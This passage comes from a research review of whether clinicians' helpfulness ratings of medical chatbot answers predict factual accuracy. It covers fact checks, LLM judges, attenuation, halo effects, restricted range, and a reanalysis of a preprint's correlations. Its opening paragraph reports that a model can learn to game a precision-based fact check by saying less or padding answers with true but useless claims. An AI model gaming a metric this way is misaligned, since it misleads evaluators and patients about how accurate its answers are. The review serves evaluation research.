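Dou and colleagues describe how a model can learn to cheat such a check by saying less or by padding its answers with true but useless statements. Adding eight such statements to the answer about warfarin would raise its precision from 7/8 to 15/16, or 94%, though the dose would still be wrong. The team adjusted the training penalty to discourage padding, for example by merging claims with the same meaning. But the benchmark's formula still divides by the total number of claims, so padding with new true statements would improve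 the result.

### Specialists and guidelines

People can also check claims by hand. Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026), in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, had three pharmacists check GPT-4o's answer to an invented patient, a 23-year-old who thinks she may be pregnant and takes isotretinoin, an acne drug that can seriously harm a fetus. The answer is from September 2024, and the model is now outdated. The pharmacists listed the claims, judged how accurate each one was, looked for contradictions, noted anything that could put the patient at risk, searched for evidence online and then considered what was missing. They counted a phrase that mentioned blood tests, urine tests and an ultrasound as three claims. They found 16 claims and rated 13 true and three mostly true. The check took an average of 18 minutes, so it would be slow to use in a study with hundreds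 of answers.

Most studies with specialists save time by giving each answer a single accuracy score. In *Comparative evaluation of the quality, reliability, and readability of five large language model responses* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), an obstetrician-gynaecologist compared 100 answers about gestational hypertension, or high blood pressure in pregnancy, with current clinical guidance. The answers came from GPT-5, Gemini, DeepSeek, Doubao and Wenxin Yiyan in November 2025. The doctor rated 23 completely accurate and 58 generally accurate with minor omissions or imprecision. The other 19 contained factual errors, and 18 of those came from Wenxin Yiyan. That model may have been at a disadvantage because the questions were in English and its developers built it mainly for Chinese.

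A single score of this kind doesn't measure factual precision. An answer with one wrong sentence out of three could get the same score as an answer with one wrong sentence out of thirty, and a rater could give a 4 either because a statement was imprecise or because something was missing.

In *Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) assessed accuracy and omissions separately in answers about rectal prolapse. Before scoring began, they wrote a checklist for each of 15 questions, using an American guideline from 2017, a Chinese expert consensus from 2022 and international guidance on emergencies. Each checklist covered the core facts, the main risks, and the warning signs that need urgent care. An answer earned 1 point for each item it covered fully and half a point for each it covered partly. For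 example, an answer that fully covered five of six items and partly covered the sixth would score 5.5 out of 6, making it 91.7% complete.

The answers dated from July 2026 and came from ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Copilot, Perplexity and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Two colorectal specialists rated 69 of the 75 answers fully accurate and found only minor inaccuracies in the rest. Critical safety information applied to 50 of the answers, and six of those left some of it out. Five of the six came from DeepSeek, although its typical answer scored 4 out of 5 for overall quality, the same as the other models'. Ten relevant answers per model are too few to establish that DeepSeek is worse than any particular rival, but the study shows that an accurate answer with a good quality score can still leave out critical safety information.

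### What makes a check independent

To compare ratings with facts, researchers need a check whose results could differ from the ratings. The checker must be someone who did not give the rating and cannot see it, and must check the answer against a source other than personal knowledge.

Someone other than the rater has to check the facts, because a specialist who has just given an answer 5 out of 5 for quality may be reluctant to find mistakes in it. Seeing the 5 could make the new checker reluctant too, so the rating has to be hidden. Two doctors who trained from the same textbooks may also miss the same error if neither looks anything up.

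The rectal prolapse check meets only the condition about sources. It used published guidelines, but the same two specialists scored the quality and accuracy of every answer. Zhang and colleagues removed the models' names, which would have stopped the specialists from favouring a particular model, but not from favouring an answer they had already rated highly. The paper describes the two evaluators as independent, as many papers do, but this means that they scored the answers without consulting each other.

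The accuracy check of the hypertension answers may be independent of the quality ratings. Two clinical experts rated quality, and Liu and colleagues describe the accuracy check separately, as the work of one obstetrician-gynaecologist who used clinical guidance. They don't say whether this doctor was also one of the two raters or had seen their scores.

HealthBench-Hallu comes closer to checking facts independently of the quality ratings. Its evidence-search software works from the claims and outside sources, not the rubric score. But an LLM judge assigns the HealthBench score, so the comparison is between two pieces of software, and Baichuan's training on the fact check weakens that comparison further. MedScore and the pharmacists' check have no quality ratings, so this kind of independence doesn't apply to them.

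The pharmacists' study shows that blinding is easy to arrange. One pharmacist finished checking before the language models began their checks, and the other two had no access to the models' verdicts. A study of ratings could also blind its fact checkers by giving one group of clinicians the answers to rate and another group a list of claims to check. A list would also keep the second group from being swayed by how well the answers were written, provided that each claim kept any conditions the answer attached to it.

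### Where fact checks go wrong

Even an independent check can miss what matters most to the patient. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that factual precision does not measure omissions, such as a missing warning about the man's bruises. A checklist like the one for rectal prolapse solves much of this problem, but specialists have to write one for every question, and it misses the same things a rubric does.

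The method also gives trivial and dangerous errors equal weight. HealthBench-Hallu's weights reflect how sure the checker is that a claim is false, not how much harm it could do, so a refuted dose and a refuted historical detail both count as 1. The accuracy scale in the hypertension study reserves its lowest scores for misleading or harmful answers, but the score depends partly on one doctor's guess about what a patient would do.

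Some errors appear only when claims are compared with each other. The answer about isotretinoin said in one place that the patient should stop taking the drug after a positive pregnancy test, and in another that she should stop immediately. The pharmacists thought she should stop at once, without waiting for a test. When Ryan and colleagues had the language models check the answer, GPT-4o and OpenBioLLM each found 13 claims, compared with the pharmacists' 16, and called all 13 true. A separate prompt for finding contradictions didn't reveal this one.

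Evidence can be disputed, out of date or missing. The main guideline for the rectal prolapse study was nine years old when the chatbots answered, so a newer recommendation could have looked like a mistake. Where guidelines have no answer, as with many of the German rheumatology patients' questions, a checker has to choose among individual studies that may disagree. Even a correct label can mislead if it leaves out safety conditions. In a separate test of 20 short statements, the pharmacists accepted that chlorphenamine, an antihistamine, can relieve allergy symptoms in babies as young as one month. OpenBioLLM's answer was that the statement is false. GPT-4o's answer was that it is true, but that babies need an adjusted dose and medical supervision, which a parent who saw only the label "true" would miss.

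### How far to trust an LLM judge

Checking thousands of claims by hand is usually too expensive, so language models do much of the checking. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used LLM judges for medical tasks, from clinical notes to patients' questions. In the studies that reported a correlation between the judge's scores and human experts' scores, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Squaring 0.69 gives 0.48, so in a typical case the judge's scores account for about half of the variation in the experts' scores. Some of the remaining variation comes from the experts' own inconsistency. The median is only a rough guide because the tasks differ so much.

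A high correlation would not be enough anyway, because it would not reveal a judge that was consistently too lenient.

LLM judges also have known biases. According to Li and colleagues, they may prefer the first of two answers, longer answers, fluent text with weak reasoning, and answers from related models. A judge may also make the same mistakes as the model it checks, which is a particular worry when GPT-4o checks its own answer, as it did for isotretinoin. Only six of the 134 studies gave the judge retrieved evidence, such as guidelines or drug references. Some others supplied a reference answer, but a judge with neither has to rely on what it learned in training.

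Judges seem to do better with single claims and good sources. Jang and colleagues used a Google model to judge models from other companies. Two of the authors also labeled 150 factual claims without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the judge agreed with these two at least as well as they agreed with each other. GPT-4o agreed with the pharmacists on all 20 short statements, though it had missed the contradiction in the full answer about isotretinoin.

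*Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that uses fixed rules about numbers, dates, negation and logic, instead of a language model, to compare summaries of patients' records with the records themselves. Its verdicts are easier to audit than a language model's, but it also makes mistakes, with a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82 on 3,786 statements. It also needs a record to check against, which patients' questions to chatbots usually don't include.

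Researchers usually validate an LLM judge by comparing it with human experts, and what this shows depends on how the experts assessed the answers. A judge that agrees with experts who looked up each claim is probably a reasonable fact checker. But if the experts gave each answer a general quality score, agreement shows that the judge can predict clinicians' ratings, and using its scores as independent evidence that those ratings are accurate would be circular.

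## What a correlation between the two can and cannot say

Suppose a clinician sorts 1,000 medical answers into helpful and unhelpful, and an independent checker sorts the same answers into accurate and inaccurate. The counts in this table are invented.

| | Helpful | Unhelpful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 700 | 50 | 750 |
| Inaccurate | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

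When both measures have only two values, Pearson's coefficient goes by the name phi. To calculate it, multiply the two counts where the clinician and the checker point the same way (700 and 150), subtract the product of the other two (50 and 100), and divide by the square root of the four totals multiplied together:

phi = (700 × 150 − 50 × 100) / √(750 × 250 × 800 × 200) = 0.58

The clinician called 100 of the 250 inaccurate answers helpful (40%), even though many researchers would call the correlation fairly strong. Someone who read only the 800 answers the clinician called helpful would get an inaccurate one 12.5% of the time.

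Phi alone doesn't determine either percentage, because it treats both kinds of mismatch alike. If the 50 and the 100 were swapped, so that the clinician disliked 100 accurate answers and liked only 50 inaccurate ones, phi would still be 0.58. But the clinician would now like 25% of the inaccurate answers instead of 40%, and only 6.7% of the answers he liked would be inaccurate. Patients would much prefer the second clinician, since an accurate answer with a poor rating does them less harm than a false one with a good rating. Researchers who report phi should also report the four counts.

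Phi also doesn't measure how bad the errors are. Suppose that 20 of the 250 inaccurate answers are dangerous, like the advice to a man on warfarin to keep taking ibuprofen, and the other 230 contain harmless slips. The clinician might have liked all 20 dangerous answers or none of them. Phi is 0.58 in both cases because the four counts are the same, but one in 40 of the answers he liked is dangerous in the first case and none is in the second.

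The coefficient can't reach 1 in this example. The clinician called 800 answers helpful but only 750 were accurate, so at least 50 helpful answers were inaccurate, and the highest possible phi is 0.87. *Deflation-Corrected Estimators of Reliability* describes how cutting a continuous scale into a few categories also lowers the observed correlation, even between two measures whose underlying values match perfectly. If the clinician had used a scale from 1 to 5 and the checker had recorded factual precision, the coefficient for the same answers might well have been higher.

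### Noise makes a correlation smaller

Ratings contain random error, and so do fact checks. Random error in either one pulls the correlation towards zero, an effect called attenuation. The English psychologist Charles Spearman, after whom the rank coefficient is named, showed how to correct for it in 1904, when he was still a graduate student, according to Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, gives the formula in its modern form:

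observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the fact check)

The true correlation is the one we would see if both measures were free of random error. For the German rheumatologists, the reliability of the mean of five scores was 0.379. Suppose, for illustration, that the fact check has a reliability of 0.8 and the true correlation is 0.9. The observed correlation would then be 0.9 × √(0.379 × 0.8), or about 0.50.

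The table shows what happens with other numbers of rheumatologists, if everything else stays the same.

| Rheumatologists per answer | Reliability of their mean score | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.109 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.379 | 0.50 |
| 33 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Using more raters per answer narrows the gap between the observed and the true correlation. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out that this gap doesn't close as the number of observations grows, so with five raters per answer, a study of 10,000 answers would only estimate the 0.50 more precisely than a study of 100.

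Because of attenuation, correlations should be higher for qualities on which raters agree more. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this pattern when it compared LLM judges with human annotators. The judges' scores date from November 2024, so the models are outdated, but the statistical reason for the pattern doesn't depend on the model.

At the other extreme, ratings can be so noisy that even a strong correlation would appear close to zero. In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, a 2026 study of emergency care, experts gave the answers generally favourable ratings, but the ICC was 0.021 for completeness and −0.180 for clarity. With a reliability of 0.021, a true correlation of 0.9 would appear as about 0.12. The formula can't be used for clarity because it would require the square root of a negative number. A researcher who found no correlation between such ratings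 and a fact check would learn very little about whether helpful answers are accurate.

Researchers often reverse the formula and publish a corrected coefficient. Here, dividing 0.50 by √(0.379 × 0.8) gives back the true correlation of 0.9. As Ellis notes, the correction works even when reliability is low, provided that the researchers know the reliability accurately. In small studies they rarely do, and sampling error can push the corrected correlation above 1, which is impossible for a real one.

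The ICC of 0.379 includes differences in strictness between the rheumatologists as error. But the same five people rated every answer, so a strict rater lowers all the averages equally and doesn't affect the correlation. An ICC that excludes those differences would be at least as high and would suit the formula better, so 0.50 is probably a little pessimistic.

Even a perfect correction only estimates how closely accuracy would follow the average opinion of a huge panel of doctors. A hospital with ratings from five doctors has to use those noisy ratings, so the uncorrected correlation of 0.50 is a better guide to what it can learn from them.

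### When one person gives both scores

The attenuation formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated, which is unlikely if the same person gives both. Thorndike (1920), in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, discussed ratings of employees at two large companies for traits such as intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability. The scores for different traits were so highly and evenly correlated that he thought the raters had formed a general opinion of each man and let it influence their ratings of specific traits. Psychologists call this the halo effect.

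A clinician who likes an answer's warm tone might raise its score for accuracy as well as for helpfulness, and one irritated by padding might lower both. The two errors go in the same direction, which adds to the correlation. Many medical studies could have this problem, including the comparison of six chatbots on diabetic kidney disease.

Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, worked out the size of such distortions for laboratory data, and the same mathematics applies to ratings. In the simplest case, where both scores are equally noisy,

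observed correlation = (*t* + *h*) / (1 + *e* + *h*)

Here *t* is the true correlation, *h* is the variance of the error that the two scores share, and *e* is the variance of the error specific to each score. Both variances are relative to the real variance between answers, which is set to 1.

Suppose the true correlation between helpfulness and accuracy is 0.3. The clinician's general impression of each answer adds a shared error (*h*) of 1 to both scores, and carelessness adds a separate error (*e*) of 0.5 to each. The observed correlation is then (0.3 + 1) / (1 + 0.5 + 1), or 0.52. If a second clinician scores accuracy instead, with as much error but with impressions unrelated to the first clinician's, *h* becomes 0, *e* becomes 1.5, and the correlation falls to 0.3 / 2.5, or 0.12.

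A published correlation of about 0.5 could therefore be a true correlation of 0.9 weakened by noise or a true correlation of 0.3 inflated by a halo effect. Only the study's methods can help us tell which is more likely.

Repeating the measurement can make this worse. If the clinician in the example scored every answer many times and averaged the scores, the careless errors would cancel out but the general impression would not. The correlation would rise to 1.3 / 2, or 0.65, even further from 0.3. Doctors seldom score the same answer ten times, but researchers can easily have an LLM judge do it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models, from Llama 3.3 to Claude Opus 4.6, score each student essay at least three times. Averaging made a judge's scores more consistent but not more accurate.

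Sunkavalli also found that the halo fell by about half when a judge scored each quality in a separate request instead of all at once. It is still unclear whether LLM judges show more of a halo than trained people. One comparison in the study suggested that they might, but a better-matched one found no good evidence of it.

Using two people doesn't always remove the halo effect either. If fluent writing sways both clinicians, their errors will still be correlated. In the invented example, if their general impressions had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the observed correlation would be (0.3 + 0.5) / 2.5, or 0.32, compared with 0.12 if those impressions were uncorrelated.

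Accurate answers may really be more helpful, so a high correlation between one person's accuracy and helpfulness scores does not prove a halo effect. Researchers can test for one by having someone else check the accuracy of the same answers and seeing how far the correlation falls. Noise could cause some of the fall, so they would also need to know how reliable both sets of accuracy scores were.

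### When nearly all the answers are good

A correlation also depends on how much the answers differ. Here are ten invented answers, two at each point on a five-point scale.

| Helpfulness rating | Factual precision of the two answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% and 60% |
| 2 | 50% and 70% |
| 3 | 60% and 80% |
| 4 | 70% and 90% |
| 5 | 80% and 100% |

Pearson's coefficient is 0.82 for all ten answers but only 0.45 for the four rated 4 or 5, although each extra rating point still goes with 10 more points of precision. The coefficient falls because of restriction of range: the ratings vary less while the scatter around the trend stays the same size, so the trend accounts for a smaller share of the variation in precision.

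This is common in studies of medical chatbots. The rheumatologists, for example, gave all four systems good average scores for correctness. In *DiaGuide-LLM*, which compared GPT-4o (now outdated) with healthcare professionals on questions about diabetes, the median scores for knowledge, empathy and helpfulness were all 4.0. A weak correlation in such a study might mean that ratings are a poor guide to accuracy, or only that there were too few bad answers to show a pattern.

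The same problem is well known in research on exams. Universities can compare admission scores with later grades only for the students they admitted, and these students mostly had high scores. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who complained more than half a century ago that people judged entrance exams by how well they predicted the order of merit among those who had already passed. An exam can be very good at screening out weak candidates even if its scores correlate only weakly with later grades among the students admitted.

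Researchers can correct for restricted range if they know how widely scores vary in the full group. *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* does this for medical students with data on everyone who applied. The full group is harder to define for a chatbot. It might be all the answers the chatbot gives to real patients, or the answers of every chatbot on the market, and each choice would give a different correction.

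Restricted range also lowers inter-rater reliability, which can distort a correction for noise. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* warns that a researcher who uses a reliability from a restricted group may greatly overestimate the true correlation. Suppose a study includes some very bad answers, which raises its raters' reliability to 0.8, and its fact check also has a reliability of 0.8. An observed correlation of 0.5 would then be corrected to 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63. A researcher who used the rheumatologists' 0.379 in place of the raters' 0.8 would get 0.91.

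The choice of answers can also inflate the correlation. Adding a few hundred answers from an obsolete model that makes obvious mistakes would widen the range of quality and raise the correlation, even if clinicians were no better at spotting the subtle errors of current models. So two studies may have different coefficients because they used different answers, even if their raters were equally good at spotting errors.

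### Hard questions

Ratings and accuracy can also rise and fall together because something else, such as the difficulty of the question, affects both. On a hard question, a model is more likely to make a mistake, and it may also write a long, hedged answer that clinicians find unhelpful whether or not it is right.

In this invented example, clinicians like 90% of the answers to easy questions and 30% of the answers to hard ones. Accuracy is also 90% on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones.

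| | Accurate and helpful | Accurate and unhelpful | Inaccurate and helpful | Inaccurate and unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 easy questions | 405 | 45 | 45 | 5 |
| 500 hard questions | 45 | 105 | 105 | 245 |
| All 1,000 | 450 | 150 | 150 | 250 |

Among the easy questions, 90% of both the helpful and the unhelpful answers are accurate. Among the hard questions, both figures are 30%. Phi is 0.375 for all 1,000 answers but exactly 0 within each group, so once we know how hard a question is, the rating doesn't help predict whether the answer is accurate.

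The ratings can help find errors in a set of answers to different questions, because 75% of the answers rated helpful are accurate, compared with 37.5% of those rated unhelpful. They work as a rough guide to which questions were hard. But they are no better than chance for deciding which of two answers to the same question to believe.

A researcher can test whether question difficulty explains the correlation by collecting several answers to each question and calculating the correlation within questions. Another option is partial correlation, which estimates how closely two measures are related after allowing for a third. This requires a measure of difficulty, and it doesn't allow for other possible causes, such as length and topic, unless the researcher measures them too.

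### Correlation and agreement

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores move together, not whether they are the same. If a checker's score is always exactly two points below a clinician's, the correlation is 1 although the two never agree. Li and colleagues note that researchers usually assess LLM judges with Cohen's kappa (an agreement statistic that allows for chance) or the ICC when the scores are categories or points on a short scale, and with Pearson's or Spearman's correlation coefficient when they are continuous.

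Some researchers use a correlation when they seem to want a measure of agreement. *Validation of the safety, empathy and utility of a large language model* tests Hazel, a chatbot for parents of autistic and neurodivergent children. Hazel and two health practitioners answered the same 50 questions, and another practitioner rated the answers without knowing their source. The researchers report a Pearson coefficient of 0.824 between the two sets of usefulness ratings to show how similar they were. The coefficient would be the same if Hazel had scored a full point lower on every question. Hazel's average of 4.8 out of 5 is much better evidence that the rater liked its answers.

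Helpfulness and factual precision are different qualities measured on different scales, so there is no reason to expect their scores to match, and a correlation is a reasonable way to compare them. But a correlation is not enough to justify a cut-off. Suppose a hospital finds in a trial that answers rated 4 or higher are nearly always accurate, and lets its chatbot send such answers to patients. A more lenient panel then replaces the original raters and rates every answer one point higher, up to a maximum of 5. The correlation with accuracy might barely change, but the chatbot would now also send patients all the answers that the first panel would have rated 3.

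LLM judges whose scores correlate similarly with human scores can still differ widely in strictness. Sunkavalli had LLM judges score 977 Brazilian essays from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on average. Replacing a judge with another version from the same developer changed scores by up to 133 points. Sunkavalli recommends adjusting a judge's scores using 30 to 100 essays that people have also marked, and periodically rescoring a fixed set to detect changes. A hospital could do the same with medical answers if the people marking them look up the facts.

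### Comparing answers or comparing models

The correlation across answers can be positive while the correlation across models is negative. In this invented example, two models answer 100 questions each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers | 80 | 50 |
| Accurate among the helpful | 60 (75%) | 45 (90%) |
| Unhelpful answers | 20 | 50 |
| Accurate among the unhelpful | 5 (25%) | 35 (70%) |
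| Accurate overall | 65% | 80% |

Within each model, answers rated helpful are more often accurate than those rated unhelpful. The correlation (phi) is 0.42 for A, 0.25 for B, and 0.25 for all 200 answers together. But A has higher ratings than B and is less accurate. A buyer who relied on the positive correlation and chose A for its ratings would get 15 more inaccurate answers per hundred than with B.

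This could easily happen in practice. If A writes in a friendly, confident style and B is terse, clinicians may rate more of A's answers helpful, whether or not the answers are accurate. They can still tell each model's better answers from its worse ones, so the correlation within each model remains positive. An answer from B that is rated unhelpful is accurate 70% of the time, nearly as often as an answer from A that is rated helpful.

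Conversely, suppose the two groups of answers in the 1,000 had come from a good model and a poor one, instead of from easy and hard questions, with the same counts. The better-rated model would be more accurate, but within each model the ratings would not help identify which answers to trust.

Correlations across models usually rest on very few data points. With two models, the coefficient is always 1 or −1 unless there is a tie. With three models, two unrelated rankings match perfectly one time in six.

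In the rheumatology study, Kremer and colleagues compared four systems. Patients and doctors both most often ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first and Google Search last. Two groups with random preferences would match on both first and last place one time in 12, so this is suggestive but fairly weak evidence that patients and doctors value the same things. The match was also partly automatic, because Google Search gave no answer to eight of the 80 questions and the researchers counted it as last for both groups on each of those.

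### Using ratings to decide what to check

A high correlation across answers means that ratings carry some information about accuracy, as long as someone other than the raters checked the facts. In the first table, where phi was 0.58, 75% of the unhelpful answers were inaccurate, compared with 12.5% of the helpful ones.

This is useful when there isn't time to check every answer. A checker who can look at only 200 of the 1,000 answers would find about 50 inaccurate ones if she chose at random, but 150 if she chose the 200 that the clinician called unhelpful. Ratings can also help to rank models for further testing, but only if someone has shown that ratings and accuracy are correlated across similar models.

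The 100 inaccurate answers she would miss are all ones the clinician liked. If these include the 20 dangerous answers, she would find none of them, whereas a random sample of 200 would contain about four. She would do better to spend most of her time on the answers with poor ratings and the rest on a random sample of the others.

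## The correlations that have been reported

No published study seems to correlate clinicians' helpfulness ratings of medical answers with an independent fact check of the same answers. One may exist under other terms, since researchers use "usefulness", "utility" and "quality" for overlapping ideas. The published correlations are between related measures, such as accuracy and completeness, or patients' satisfaction and doctors' assessments. What we can learn from each depends largely on who supplied the two scores.

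### When the same clinicians give both scores

*Accuracy and Reliability of Chatbot Responses to Physician Questions* (Goodman and colleagues, 2023) tested versions of ChatGPT that are now long outdated. According to McKnight's Senior Living, 33 physicians in 17 specialties wrote 284 questions. Physicians scored each answer for accuracy on a six-point scale and for completeness on a three-point scale. The Spearman correlation between the two scores was 0.4, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) of 0.3 to 0.5.

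The median accuracy score was 5.5 out of 6, so restricted range probably lowered the correlation. Differences in question difficulty may have raised it, since median accuracy fell from 6.0 on easy questions to 5.0 on hard ones. Completeness is also only one part of helpfulness, because a complete answer can still make the one line a patient needs hard to find.

*Expert-rated accuracy and safety of patient-facing dental radiology responses* reports a fuller set of correlations. Evaluators scored 60 answers from three AI configurations on several qualities, and the researchers averaged each answer's scores across evaluators. The table shows how accuracy correlated with the other qualities. The intervals are approximate and calculated from the number of answers.

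| Accuracy compared with | Spearman's coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.985 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Relevance | 0.859 | 0.77 to 0.91 |
| Misinformation (lower is better) | −0.809 | −0.88 to −0.70 |
| Clarity | 0.465 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Completeness | 0.454 | 0.23 to 0.63 |

The correlation of 0.985 between accuracy and safety is suspiciously high. If the errors in the two scores were unrelated, the attenuation formula implies that both scores would need a reliability of about 0.985, even if the true correlation were perfect. Ratings from panels of clinicians are rarely close to that reliable. More likely, the evaluators treated accuracy and safety as nearly the same thing, or based one score on the other. The researchers warn against interpreting the scores as independent outcomes.

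The correlation between safety and completeness was only 0.455. An answer that leaves out an urgent warning is both incomplete and unsafe, so we might expect omissions to lower both scores. Perhaps most of the omissions in these answers were harmless, or perhaps the evaluators looked for danger mainly in what the answers said.

*Evaluation of Arabic-Language AI Chatbot Responses to Migraine-Related Questions*, which covers ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok, may report the nearest thing to a correlation between helpfulness and accuracy. The Global Quality Score, a five-point scale that takes account of how useful the information is to patients, had a Spearman correlation of 0.769 with accuracy. A version of the DISCERN questionnaire, which rates the reliability of health information, had a correlation of only 0.412 with accuracy. How closely quality follows accuracy therefore depends a good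 deal on the quality scale used. If the same raters scored both quality and accuracy, as is usual, the 0.769 also includes any halo effect in their ratings.

Some parts of helpfulness may be largely unrelated to accuracy. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, a study of answers in English and Chinese about a hip disease, found no significant correlation between how actionable the advice was and either its clinical accuracy or the severity of its safety risks. The result doesn't rule out a modest correlation. The researchers point out that patients may be more likely to follow clear, actionable advice, which could increase the harm when the advice is wrong.

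*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) has data that would allow a larger comparison. In that study, 149 US physicians compared answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence without knowing which system had written them. The 620 questions came from physicians who use OpenEvidence. The raters made 1,156 pairwise ratings, each covering accuracy, clinical utility and three other qualities. Two physicians who rated the same pair agreed about 75% of the time. But each physician judged both accuracy and utility, so a correlation between them would still compare two judgments by the same person.

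### Clinicians' preferences and their own safety scores

The most ambitious study of this kind is *Preferred, Not Safer*, a preprint by Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026). It uses data from MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians see two answers without the models' names, choose the better one, and score the answers on several criteria from −2 to +2. At least 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries made 26,804 choices between answers from 13 models, none of them current. The researchers count a score of −1 or −2 for accuracy or harmlessness as a clinically meaningful failure.

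They conclude that preference is a poor guide to safety. Their main example is the most preferred model, which failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for a "more conservative" model. The table shows their results for 12 of the models. The preference scores come from the Bradley-Terry model and can be negative.

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | Tested on images |
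|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | No |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | No |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% | Yes |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | Yes |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% | No |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% | Yes |
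| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | Yes |

The conservative model in the example is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came second in preference. Its confidence interval overlaps the leader's, so a hospital choosing between the two most preferred models would have had a fair chance of picking the safer one.

Elhassan and colleagues report a Pearson coefficient of −0.61 and a Spearman coefficient of −0.64 between preference and harmlessness failures. It isn't clear whether they used preference scores, where higher is better, or preference ranks, where 1 is best. If they used scores, the negative correlation would mean that preferred models failed less often, which is the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. If they used ranks, it would mean that preferred models failed more often.

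Neither version can be reproduced from the table. Recalculating with the preference scores gives −0.06 for both coefficients, and using ranks gives 0.11 and 0.06. The missing thirteenth model can't explain the difference, because Spearman's coefficient with the preference scores would stay between about −0.26 and 0.17 wherever that model came in the two orderings.

A correlation near zero would still support a version of the paper's claim, because a buyer could then learn almost nothing about a model's failure rate from its popularity. But with only 12 models, the 95% interval around −0.06 runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.5, so the true correlation could be fairly strong in either direction.

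The researchers acknowledge that the models were also given different tasks. Five models answered questions about images such as ECGs (traces of the heart's electrical activity), and those five had the five highest accuracy failure rates. Across all models, 89.9% of answers about ECGs failed on accuracy or harmlessness, compared with 3.6% of those about reproductive health. A model's failure rate therefore depends heavily on which questions it was given.

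Across all 12 models, the correlation between preference score and accuracy failures is −0.17. Without the five models that saw images, it is 0.72, so the preferred text-only models tended to fail more often, as Elhassan and colleagues would expect. But much of this correlation comes from the two Llama models, which were unpopular and had no accuracy failures. Their average accuracy scores have very wide confidence intervals, which suggests that few clinicians rated them. Without those two, the correlation across the remaining five models is 0.42.

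Other figures in the preprint are hard to reconcile. No model in the table fails on harmlessness more than 18.0% of the time, yet a breakdown by question length gives failure rates of 22.0% for short questions and 36.9% for long ones. The thirteenth model could produce those averages only if it failed far more often than the others and made up a large part of the data. A similar breakdown by answer length gives correlations between preference and accuracy of 0.62 for short answers and 0.01 for long ones. For harmlessness, the correlations are 0.25 and −0.14. If these correlations are right, preference follows accuracy only when answers are short, but the figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

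### The choices one pair at a time

The individual choices are better evidence than the model averages because both answers in a pair respond to the same question. For 5,168 comparisons, the researchers had the clinician's scores for both answers and the other features they wanted to study. The table shows how the clinician scored the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The first two rows are calculated from the published figures.

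| Score of the chosen answer | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

When clinicians gave the two answers different scores for accuracy, they chose the higher-scoring one 97% of the time (61.0 out of 63.1). When the scores for harmlessness differed, they did so 93% of the time.

Elhassan and colleagues instead emphasise the sum of the last two rows, reporting that between 39% and 46% of choices "carry no positive safety signal" on any one criterion. Most of these choices are ties. A clinician who thinks two answers are equally harmless has to choose on other grounds, and clarity is a reasonable one. Ties are worrying only when both answers are dangerous, but the published totals don't separate those ties from the harmless ones.

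But the 97% doesn't show that clinicians reliably pick the answer that is actually more accurate. The same clinician made the choice and gave both scores, so the halo effect could have made the choice match the scores, and errors the clinician didn't recognise would have affected neither.

The strong link within pairs is compatible with the near-zero correlation across models because preference, unlike failure, is judged relative to an opponent. A model compared mainly with weak opponents on hard questions can score well on preference while failing most of the time.

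### What predicts a clinician's choice

Elhassan and colleagues also measured how well different features of the answers predict which one a clinician will choose. They used McFadden's pseudo-R², defined as

pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the model / log-likelihood of a coin toss)

The log-likelihood measures how much probability a model gave to the choices clinicians made. Pseudo-R² is 0 for a model that does no better than a coin toss and 1 for a model that predicts every choice with certainty. The last column of the table converts pseudo-R² into an average probability (a geometric mean), equal to 0.5 raised to the power of 1 − pseudo-R².

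| Features in the model | Pseudo-R² | Average probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
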